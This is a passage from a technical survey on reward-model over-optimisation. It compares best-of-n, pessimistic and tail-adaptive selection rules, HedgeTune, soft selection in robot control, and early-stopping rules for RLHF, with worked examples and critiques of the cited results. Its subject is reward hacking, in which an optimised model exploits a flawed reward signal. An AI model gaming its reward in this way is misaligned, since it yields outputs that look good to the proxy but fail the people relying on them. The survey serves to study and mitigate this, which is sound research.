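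The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at 8,192, where best-of-n is most likely to over-optimise. They report that best-of-n with a properly tuned n performs about as well as their rule. They attribute this to the answers being simply right or wrong. A comparator that draws from the base policy until it gets a correct answer has the same ratio for every correct answer, so C equals C∞, and in theory best-of-n should be close to optimal.

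In theory, the advantage should be larger where answers vary in quality, for example when a grader checks the whole proof and not only the final result. The only test of this kind used 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o-mini compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the base policy. It used 5 random subsets per prompt instead of 50, and the results were too noisy to distinguish the two rules. The experiments therefore support the claim that the rule limits the damage from a weak reward model, but they do not show that it beats a well-tuned best-of-n.

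### Choosing β without knowing C or ε

The ideal β, ε/√C, depends on two quantities that a developer doesn't know and that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose ε is 0.01 for every prompt. On an easy question that the base policy gets right nine times in ten, C is about 1.1 and the ideal β is 0.0095. On a hard question that it gets right once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000 and the ideal β is 0.0003, about 30 times smaller. Using one β for all prompts will therefore keep selection too close to the base policy on some prompts and let it depart too far on others.

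The researchers tried a range of values of β and reported the best. They do not describe using separate questions to choose β, so the published gains are probably a little too high. In tests with Mistral-7B, a fairly wide range of β reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it usually took tuning. Accuracy also dipped slightly at small values of β, which the researchers attribute to a shortcut in their implementation that returned the best-of-n answer whenever no candidate was accepted. They also used the same set of answers to calculate t and to choose from, although the theory requires two separate sets.

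We can set β = ε without knowing C. The bound is then √(C·ε²) + ε·C + ε, or about 0.14 in the running example, which is worse than the 0.09 from the ideal β but less than half of the best-of-n figure. Huang, Zhan and their colleagues recommend a similar choice for training, and acknowledge that they know of no way to find the ideal value from data. Setting β = ε still requires an estimate of ε, and therefore some answers with known true rewards.

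A developer who has such answers could also use them to tune n, by looking for the threshold at which reward hacking begins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this threshold formally. Both methods have one number to tune, but tuning β has the advantage that a later increase in the computing budget cannot push the system past the guaranteed level, whereas a best-of-n system that uses the extra computation to generate more candidates can start to over-optimise again.

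## When a penalty removes good answers

A rule that avoids overrated answers will also pass over some good ones. With a good reward model, for example, InferenceTimePessimism did worse than plain best-of-n. How much this matters depends partly on how one measures success. Huang, Block and their colleagues used average true reward and concluded that best-of-n falls short of the best possible rule. In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Ved Sriraman and Block used a different measure and found that well-tuned best-of-n needs no penalty.

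### Success measured by win rate

They measure the win rate against a fresh answer from the base policy, counting ties as half a win. They argue that this suits open-ended text because raters usually compare answers, and nobody observes a numerical true reward.

An answer's win rate depends only on its rank. Suppose the base policy writes a brilliant answer once in 1,000 samples, and a selection rule rejects it and returns an answer at the 99th percentile. The win rate falls by about one point, even if the brilliant answer is a hundred times more valuable than the one returned.

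The analysis relies on two quantities:

- **Pairwise error, εₚ,** is how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two answers from the base policy is better. A tie under only one of them counts as half a disagreement.
- **Excess, E(M),** is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the base policy's. It is the average of max(0, π*(y)/π(y) − M) over the base policy's answers, where π* is the comparator and π is the base policy.

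Suppose the comparator always answers from the best 2% of the base policy's answers. Each of those answers is then 50 times as likely as under the base policy, so E(M) is 1 − M/50 for M up to 50 and zero for larger M.

Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the comparator's by at most

n·εₚ + E(n).

The first term covers errors that selection exploits, and the second covers good answers that the sample misses. In the example with εₚ = 0.001, the bound is 0.81 at n = 10, where the sample misses most of the comparator's answers. It drops to 0.05 at n = 50, then rises to 1 by n = 1,000, where it guarantees nothing.

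They also prove that for any selection rule, there is a problem where the shortfall is at least about as large as the smallest value of M·εₚ + E(M). With the best choice of n, best-of-n matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier proof that best-of-n falls short used reward errors on rare answers of very high value, which hardly affect the win rate.

### Returning a random answer from the top

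With a large n, such as 10,000, best-of-n would still usually return the worthless but top-scored answer from the previous section, which the base policy writes once in 10,000 samples.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw n answers, keep the n/M with the highest scores, and return one of those at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 50, for instance, the rule picks at random from the top 20. No answer can become more than M times as likely as under the base policy, so the rule returns the worthless answer at most 0.5% of the time, however large n is. The bound becomes

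E(M) + M·εₚ + 1/n,

which only improves as n grows. Because the rule uses only the order of the scores, neither their scale nor the reward model's arbitrary zero point affects it.

However, the extra draws add little. By the reward model's own ranking, a random pick from the top 2% beats 99% of the base policy's answers on average, and so does the winner of best-of-99. Someone who knows the right M could therefore run best-of-n with a similar n and avoid the extra draws. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a system needs protection against a large n.

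They also show that on specially constructed problems, InferenceTimePessimism can do worse than their rule by an arbitrarily large factor when judged by win rate, even with its best β. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often such problems arise.

The guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. The single reward models in earlier sections agreed with the labels on about 71% to 83% of pairs. If a third of the disagreement came from reward model errors, εₚ would be between 0.05 and 0.1, and n·εₚ would reach 1 between n = 10 and n = 20. Judging answers against a different model, such as GPT-4, multiplies the error term by the largest ratio between that model's probabilities and the base policy's, which can be enormous for long answers.

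A dull reply and a dangerous one also count the same toward win rate if both lose the comparison. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a good average reward when rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying every true reward by 1,000 changes no comparison but makes any loss of reward 1,000 times larger.

### Light and heavy tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, keep average true reward as the measure and vary the amount of caution from prompt to prompt. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and look at how many candidates come close to 1. In their model, the share of answers scoring within u of the maximum is

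u^(1/κ).

A small κ means a light tail, where high scores are rare, and a large κ means a heavy tail, where many answers score near the maximum. This use of "heavy tail" is unusual, because the term normally describes extreme values far above the rest.

The table compares a light and a heavy tail under this formula.

| | Light tail, κ = 0.5 | Heavy tail, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring above 0.9 | 1% | 32% |
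| Answers scoring above 0.99 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average score of a random pick from the top tenth | 0.79 | 0.997 |
| Average score of the best of 100 | 0.91 | 0.9998 |

Taking the best of 100 answers instead of a random one from the top tenth raises the score by 0.12 with the light tail but only 0.003 with the heavy tail, where even a small error in the reward model can decide which answer is selected. Best-of-100 can make an answer up to 100 times as likely in either case, so the smaller gain is a good reason to select more cautiously when many scores are near the top.

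### How Best-of-Tails adjusts to each prompt

Best-of-Tails works as follows:

1. Draw n answers and score them from 0 to 1.
2. Take the K highest scores, with K equal to the square root of n. For each one, divide the next-highest answer's distance from 1 (the answer ranked K + 1) by this answer's distance from 1, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the estimate of κ, known as the Hill estimator.
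3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts.
4. Give each answer the weight (1 + (α − 1) × score/β)^(1/(α − 1)), and return one at random in proportion to the weights.

As α approaches 1, the weights approach exp(score/β), the same as under a KL penalty. At α = 2 they are 1 + score/β, which is linear in the score. For α between 1 and 2, the weights come from the Tsallis divergence, a family that runs from KL to chi-squared.

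Suppose there are nine candidates, so K = 3, and κ₀ is 0.5. If the top four scores are 0.80, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70, their distances from 1 are 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. The estimate of κ is the average of log(0.30/0.20), log(0.30/0.24) and log(0.30/0.26), which is 0.26, so α is 1.34. If the top four scores are instead 0.99, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.80, the estimate is 1.84 and α is 1.79.

The effect of α on selection is very uneven. With β = 0.1, this is how many times likelier an answer scoring 1.0 is than one scoring 0.5:

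| κ compared with κ₀ | α | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1 | 148 |
| One quarter | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Equal | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Four times | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Very large | 2 | 1.8 |

At this β, the rule is close to its most cautious setting for most prompts with a κ above the median.

The estimate is also noisy, with a typical relative error of about 1/√K, which is 18% with 1,024 candidates and 35% with 64. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples of fewer than 50 and prompts whose scores form several clusters.

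### What the experiments and the theory support

Hsu and colleagues tested three base policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters with four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and college questions from MMLU. They also tested a smaller base policy on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended prompts, with a gold reward model. They varied n from 1 to 1,024 and compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism.

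They plot the gains as true reward against the reward model's score. Best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails' advantage depended on the combination of models and task. It beat every other rule with Mistral-7B and a Gemma reward model on MATH, but only matched best-of-n with Llama models on MMLU. With Gemma models on GSM8K, it was close to InferenceTimePessimism. An adaptive rule should behave like this, since its main benefit is avoiding the wrong fixed rule.

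The comparison with InferenceTimePessimism may be unfair. Hsu and colleagues write the method's weights without the constant t that lets the original rule discard low scores. Without t, an answer scoring 1.0 can never be more than twice as likely as one scoring 0.5, however small β is. If the experiments used these weights, that could explain some of the early levelling-off.

Their theoretical argument for caution with heavy tails is weaker than it looks. They compare upper bounds on regret under exponential and linear weights. Each bound multiplies the reward error ε by a distortion factor √C, where C is the policy coverage calculated for the selected answers. For exponential weights and a heavy tail, they approximate √C by 1 + 1/(4β²κ), which grows very quickly as β shrinks.

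With κ = 10 and β = 0.1, the approximation gives 3.5, but the exact value is 1.11, compared with 1.02 for linear weights. The exponential weights also raise the average score by 0.081, about twice the 0.039 gain from linear weights. The bounds subtract ε times the distortion factor from the score gain, which favours the exponential weights unless ε is above about 0.45. A reward model with that much error would be of little use when scores range from 0 to 1. The main support for Best-of-Tails therefore comes from its experiments.

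### When the lowest possible reward is zero for every answer

Best-of-Tails still gives every candidate some chance, but a stricter form of pessimism can reject all of them. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows this for a learner that starts without a reward model. Every answer is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The learner has labelled examples and a set of possible reward functions, including the true one.

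The learner draws enough candidates that at least one is almost certainly good. If the base policy is right at least one time in ten, 46 candidates are enough for 99% confidence. The learner then rules out any reward function that contradicts its data or gives no candidate a reward of 1. The pessimistic rule scores each answer by the lowest reward that any remaining function gives it, and the learner returns an answer that still scores 1.

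This works when the answers have a natural order of safety. Suppose the question is how much weight a shelf can hold, and any figure up to the shelf's true limit counts as good. The learner has no data on this shelf, and its candidates are 30 kg and 40 kg. At least one of them is good, and if 40 kg is good then so is 30 kg. The lowest possible reward is therefore 1 for 30 kg and 0 for 40 kg, so the rule correctly returns 30 kg.

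A learner that fixed its yes-or-no reward function before seeing the candidates could not make this inference. Hanneke and colleagues consider a base policy that writes the highest acceptable answer and the next one up, which is unacceptable, equally often. On new prompts, a learner with a fixed reward function misjudges half of this policy's answers on average.

In the case where pessimism fails, every prompt has the same two possible answers, A and B. A is always good, and B may or may not be, except on one unknown prompt where the roles are reversed. The learner sees a new prompt with both answers among the candidates, and its data have not revealed which prompt is the exception. These possibilities remain:

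| | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, B is bad | 1 | 0 |
| Exceptional prompt, A is bad | 0 | 1 |
| Either kind of prompt, both are good | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest possible reward | 0 | 0 |

The pessimistic rule rejects both answers, although at least one of them must be good. Always choosing A would be wrong on at most one prompt, but the rule gives that exception as much weight as all the ordinary prompts combined.

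The two cases differ because the 30 kg answer scores well under all the remaining reward functions, while no answer does in the second case. The minimum rule for ensembles has a similar weakness, since one very low score is enough to reject an answer. A penalty that takes probabilities into account, such as Hahami and colleagues' formula with a moderate β, would barely lower A's score if A were almost certainly good.

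Hanneke and colleagues instead propose a tournament. The learner trains on pairs with one good and one bad answer, then compares every pair of candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins. If it correctly judges every pair that contains one good and one bad candidate, each good answer beats all the bad ones. A bad answer can beat only other bad answers, so it has fewer wins than any good answer.

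They prove that this kind of learning is possible exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of preferences. The shelf example has dimension 0, because a higher figure can never be good when a lower one is bad. The second example has dimension 1, so pessimism fails even in one of the simplest learnable cases.

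The tournament's guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. For a base policy that is right one time in ten and a target of 99% success, the proof uses 53 candidates and requires a pairwise error of about four in a million. The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and that each training prompt comes with labels for many answers, whereas most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt.

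### Checking whether a penalty is worth its cost

A developer should first decide whether win rate is the right measure. If users choose between broadly acceptable answers, Sriraman and Block's result supports plain best-of-n with a carefully chosen n. If a few answers could do serious harm, average reward is the better measure, provided the reward scale reflects that harm.

Measuring the pairwise error requires labelled pairs of answers from the base policy. If the reward model agrees with the labels on all 300 pairs in a test, its error is probably below 1%. But raters often disagree with each other, so such a test is much better at exposing a poor reward model than at confirming an excellent one. On tasks with checkable answers, the base policy's accuracy indicates how large M should be. If one answer in 50 is correct, M = 50 is enough to match a comparator that picks any correct answer,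 and a larger M mostly adds risk. The share of correct answers differs between prompts, so no single M will suit all of them.

The tail estimate needs no labels, but it changes when the same constant is added to every score. Lowering all four scores in the heavy-tailed example by 0.1 reduces the estimate of κ from 1.84 to 0.76, although the order of the answers and the gaps between them stay the same. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons can shift like this from prompt to prompt. The estimate also doesn't show whether high-scoring answers are good, since a prompt that the base policy nearly always answers well can also have a heavy tail. A developer could group labelled prompts by their estimated κ and check whether best-of-n starts to over-optimise sooner in the heavy-tailed group.

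A developer can count how often a pessimistic rule rejects every candidate, and check some of those answers by hand. If many are good, the rule is too strict. Nobody can verify from data that the set of possible reward functions includes the true one.

The most direct way to test whether a penalty removes good answers is to run selection with and without it on labelled prompts and look at the cases where the choice changes. For example, if the penalty replaces 60 bad answers with good ones and 40 good answers with bad ones among 1,000 prompts, accuracy rises by two percentage points. It would have risen by six if the penalty had made the same 60 corrections without removing the 40 good answers.

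## Deciding when to stop optimising

A penalty changes which candidate is selected, but a developer can also leave the scores unchanged and optimise them less. This means deciding how many candidates to draw, how strongly to favour the top-scoring one and, if the reward model is also used to train the base policy, when to stop training. (Abandoning a single answer midway is a form of abstention.) The developer can change the first two settings for each prompt, but training for too long leaves them with a worse model.

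### When more candidates start to hurt

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues study how the true reward of the selected answer changes with n. They replace each score with its percentile u among the base policy's answers, so the winner of best-of-n has density n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, the expected true reward of the winner is

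f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem allows four outcomes, despite its name, "the inevitability of reward hacking". The outcome depends on how true reward changes with the score at each end of the range.

| Among the lowest scores, true reward | Among the highest scores, true reward | As n grows, the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Keeps improving |
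| Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Improves, then gets worse |
| Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Gets worse, then improves |
| Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Gets worse from the start |

Reward hacking is inevitable only when the score predicts true reward well at the low end of its range and poorly at the high end. Even then, true reward can peak below n = 1, in which case a single draw is best.

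In their illustration, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best answers are at about the 92nd percentile of the score. The integral then has a simple solution. With r(u) rescaled to have a maximum of 1, it gives these values:

| n | Average percentile of the winner's score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 92 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 98 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.27 |
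| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.03 |

Contrary to the theorem, f(n) can have more than one turning point even when the true reward is bounded. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good (reward 1), as are those in the top 0.1%, and all others are worthless (reward 0). Then f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50 and climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, f(n) does have a single peak if r(u) rises and then falls only once, as in the illustration. That may describe the average over many prompts, but it need not hold for any one of them. For example, the gold score fell and then recovered on Gao and colleagues' riddle about the sponge.

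### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the n at which true reward peaks. At the peak, a small increase in n neither helps nor hurts, so the derivative of f(n) is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. For n = 12, that is the 92nd percentile. Increasing n slightly takes probability from answers below this point and gives it to answers above it, and the equation holds when the gain and the loss cancel out. The algorithm works as follows:

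1. Collect answers that have both a reward model score and a true reward.
2. Convert the scores to percentiles.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate the integral by summing over the labelled answers.
4. Adjust n until the sum is zero, then round it to a whole number.

The true rewards can come from a stronger language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. The developer needs these rewards only once, for calibration, and does not need access to the base policy's probabilities.

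How many labels this takes depends on where the peak is. At n = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about ten from that range. Because the scores are available before labelling, a developer can label more of the high-scoring answers and weight them to correct for the oversampling. The percentiles should be calculated separately for each prompt, since best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt and the zero point of the scores can shift between prompts.

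Solving for a zero derivative can fail when r(u) has several peaks, because the derivative is also zero at a low point. In the example with two good ranges, the algorithm could settle at the bottom of the dip between them. Using the same labels to estimate f(n) for every n, and choosing the n with the highest estimate, avoids this problem. Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search over settings can also find a good operating point.

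### Drawing a random number of candidates

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The extra candidate ensures at least one answer. With μ = 9, the system generates ten candidates on average, and usually between six and fourteen.

The reason for randomising n is theoretical. Among all ways of selecting answers with a given KL divergence from the base policy, the one with the highest average score weights each answer by exp(score/β) for some β. Sampling from this distribution exactly is impractical for a language model, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Best-of-Poisson comes very close. Its winner scores below percentile u only if the extra candidate does, which has probability u, and all n′ others do too, which has probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Differentiating the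 product gives the density

(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u)).

At the same average score, Khalaf and colleagues find that its KL divergence exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007 nats.

However, plain best-of-n leaves little room for improvement. The same calculation puts it within 0.03 nats of the minimum for any n, and within about 0.006 for n near 9. Best-of-Poisson's practical advantage is that μ can vary continuously, whereas n must be a whole number, but its response time varies from one request to the next. Best-of-Poisson also gives no protection against overrated answers. In the experiments, its true reward rose and then fell as μ increased, much as best-of-n's did as n increased, so a developer has to tune μ in the same way.

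### What the experiments with HedgeTune showed

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on an artificial problem. They had a small Pythia model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, scored them with a reward model and treated those scores as the true reward. To create a flawed proxy, they reversed the relation between score and true reward among the top 5% to 20% of summaries. They then tried best-of-n with n up to 1,000 and measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%.

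The true reward rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune found the peak. When only the top 5% of scores were wrong, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. This test confirms that the calculation works when the true reward of all 60,000 answers is available, but tuning with a few hundred labels across varied prompts is harder.

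A more realistic test used Coste and colleagues' data, with 12,600 answers to each prompt and a gold reward model as the true reward. The researchers trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, repeated each setting with four random seeds, and evaluated the proxies on 800 prompts. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, choosing n or μ at the peak avoided the loss, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting reached the peak without falling afterwards. If a proxy's scores conflict with the gold model's throughout, the best setting ignores them and returns a random candidate. The researchers report curves for individual proxies but no average gain, so the size of the benefit in realistic conditions remains unclear.

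### Favouring the top score less strongly

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability

exp(β · scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · scoreⱼ).

At β = 0 every candidate has an equal chance, which is the same as sampling once from the base policy. As β grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. (A larger β here means less caution, the reverse of its role in InferenceTimePessimism.) Take the four scores from the example of that method:

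| β | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% | 29% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 12% | 87% |

With β fixed, the average score of the selected answer levels off as n grows. If the scores are percentiles, soft best-of-n with β = 20 and a very large n returns answers at the 95th percentile on average. Plain best-of-19 does the same, with nearly the same KL divergence, so someone who knows the right β could draw about β candidates and take the best. Softening is more useful when n is already large for some other reason, or may grow later. Finding β can be harder than finding n, because the single-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues found that simple versions of HedgeTune became numerically unstable for soft best-of-n.

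Gholamali Aminian and colleagues analyse the effect of β in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. They measure regret against a policy that always returns the truly best answer, and define the reward model's error at a given β as

T(β) = (1/β) · log(average of exp(β · error²)),

where the average is over the base policy's answers. Near β = 0, T(β) is the ordinary mean squared error. As β grows, it puts more weight on rare, large errors, until at infinity it equals the largest squared error on any answer. In the earlier example of a reward model whose only error is to overrate one answer in 10,000 by 1, √T(β) is 0.01 near β = 0, about 0.05 at β = 5, 0.34 at β = 10 and 1 at infinity.

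For a very large n, their main result bounds the regret as follows:

- **Soft best-of-n:** √T(β) · (√C₁ + √C₂) + log(C₂)/β
- **Best-of-n:** √T(∞) · (√C₁ + √C₂)

C₁ is one divided by the probability that the base policy writes a top-scored answer, and C₂ is the same for a truly best answer. At smaller n, both bounds have another term because the sample can miss good answers. Softening replaces the reward model's worst error with an average error, but adds log(C₂)/β to the bound because the rule sometimes returns a lower-ranked answer. Softening gives the lower bound when the reduction in error outweighs this added term. With a perfect reward model, there is no error to reduce, so plain best-of-n has the lower bound.

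These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they cannot show which rule performs better on a given prompt. The bounds are also very loose for free text, where any one wording is extremely unlikely. If the base policy writes its best answer once in a million samples, √C₂ is 1,000, and √T(β) would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to guarantee anything.

Aminian and colleagues tested the idea with OLMo-2 1B as the base policy, on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They drew up to 256 candidates and had a language model judge how harmless the selected answer was. With the weak reward model, Beaver 7B, performance declined at large n and softening reduced the decline, but the harmlessness score stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 across all settings. With the strong reward model, ArmoRM, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. Softening could recover only a few hundredths of a point,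 far less than a developer would gain by switching to ArmoRM.

### Soft selection in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements. A physics simulator, acting as the verifier, predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and task progress. The robot followed the selected sequence for five control steps before choosing again. The test ran entirely in simulation, with ten attempts at each of 60 task cases.

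The researchers added one of three errors to the verifier: random errors of about 10 cm in predicted object positions, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. They measured how often the robot completed the task without breaking a safety constraint, and how often it broke one. Going from no selection (n = 1) to n = 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% on average with the flawed verifiers, compared with 49.8% with an accurate one.

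Some groups of tasks did show reward hacking. On the hardest human-safety tasks, when the arm responded too strongly in the verifier's simulation, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and the share of attempts with violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups because the effect was clear in them.

They then divided the scores by their typical spread, kept n at 75, and tried soft selection with β at 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table compares the settings they highlight with always taking the top score.

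| Verifier's error | β | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Object positions | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The gains are modest. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so a difference of about four points in safe completion is only about 1.5 standard errors. These values of β were also chosen using the same attempts that produced the reported figures. No single β was best for both safe completion and violations under every kind of error, and very soft selection (β = 0.5) lost most of the benefit of choosing at all.

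In two of the three cases, soft selection with a flawed verifier completed more tasks safely than always taking the top choice of an accurate one, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the added errors. The verifier looks only five steps ahead, and the next move it scores highest isn't always best for the whole task. On the human-safety tasks, where reward hacking was clearest, soft selection with β = 16 completed 34 of 50 attempts safely, compared with 35 for always taking the top choice, but attempts with violations fell from nine to six.

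A larger n also made the robot choose more actions that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe. In one comparison using the same saved candidates and a rule that rejected every action predicted to be unsafe, the robot chose such actions in 95 decisions at n = 5 and 161 at n = 75. No filter that relies on the verifier's predictions can remove these mistakes, but drawing fewer candidates reduces them.

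Khattar and colleagues also used scores from the accurate simulator to find better weights for safety and task progress. With soft selection, these weights raised safe completions on the human-safety tasks from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across the 57 cases held out from the fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm responded too strongly, and both measures got worse when it responded too weakly. A setting tuned on a few labelled cases can help a lot on some tasks and hurt on others.

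### When to halt a training run

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. They treat a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these lists, and training moves the policy in that direction.

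The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. At first, training can move the policy straight in the direction of the proxy reward. When the policy reaches a side, it has to move along that side, and each further side turns it a bit more away from the proxy's direction. Progress on the proxy slows, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

The rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops training when

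(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its rate of progress is cos φ times the maximum. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further θ away on the other side, and it starts to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. That is exactly when cos φ drops below sin θ. With θ = 10°, training can continue until its rate of progress falls to 17% of the maximum. With θ = 30° it must stop at 50%, and with θ = 60° at 87%. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

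This rule applies the minimum rule's pessimism to every reward function within θ of the proxy. If progress on the proxy only slows, the rule picks the point on the training path with the best worst case. If progress sometimes speeds up again, the rule still prevents a fall in the true reward but may stop too soon. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than θ, there is no guarantee.

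Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where they knew the true reward. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments without early stopping, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. That is a large loss, given that four out of five runs had no fall to prevent. The rule stops as soon as the reward would fall under any reward function within θ, even if it would still rise under nearly all the others. The loss was smaller when θ was small, so a more accurate reward model also reduces the reward lost by stopping early. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

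The method would be difficult to apply to a language model. The list of how often the model takes each action in each situation is far too long to write down, and estimating it from samples takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. A developer would also have to estimate θ, for example from expert judgements of the true reward.

### Stopping when an ensemble disagrees

Disagreement among reward models can be measured without estimating θ and tends to rise during RLHF, so an obvious rule is to halt training when disagreement passes some threshold. No published experiment appears to have tested such a rule directly, so it remains an open question how to set the threshold and how much true reward the rule would save.

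The closest test of halting on a warning signal is in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). It used MOP, a detector of reward hacking, rather than ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. In GPT-4's judgments on two sets of prompts, stopping early substantially improved the results of training with an ordinary reward model. Stopping early also beat training with a KL penalty, which limits how far the model can improve as well as how far it can go wrong.

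Other methods respond to disagreement by lowering the reward, without halting the run. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) describes an ensemble with each member trained on a different part of the data. When the standard deviation of the members' scores exceeds a threshold, the output gets zero reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reduces the reward gradually as disagreement grows, and reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots.

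Setting a doubtful reward to zero only works if zero is a poor reward. The zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, so a bad answer might score −2, and replacing that with zero would encourage the policy to produce answers that the ensemble disagrees about. Coste and colleagues avoided this by using their variance penalty and minimum rule in reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reports that adding a suitable KL penalty eliminated over-optimisation, which reduces the need for a stopping rule.

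The trigger level is hard to set. Disagreement between reward models can rise while the policy is still improving, because better answers are also unfamiliar, so a low trigger would end good runs early. Disagreement may not rise at all when every reward model shares the same error. To set a level, a developer would need earlier runs that continued past the peak in true reward, with true reward measured throughout, and would have to assume that the next run will behave similarly.

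Someone who can measure true reward during training could use it directly to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler that does this on platforms running many training jobs, stopping a job based on its scores on separate evaluations. In simulation, 98% of the jobs it flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy jobs. On workloads with many RLHF jobs, it cut wasted computation by 22%. A rule that stopped every job at a fixed point produced far more false alarms, and one that waited for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many cases.

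### Collecting new labels instead

All these stopping rules keep the reward model fixed. In iterated RLHF, a developer instead collects new preferences on the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model on them and continues optimising. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, and used the proxy to train a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps.

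In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh each round still scored above zero at that distance. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Every design tested still showed slight over-optimisation after the fourth round.

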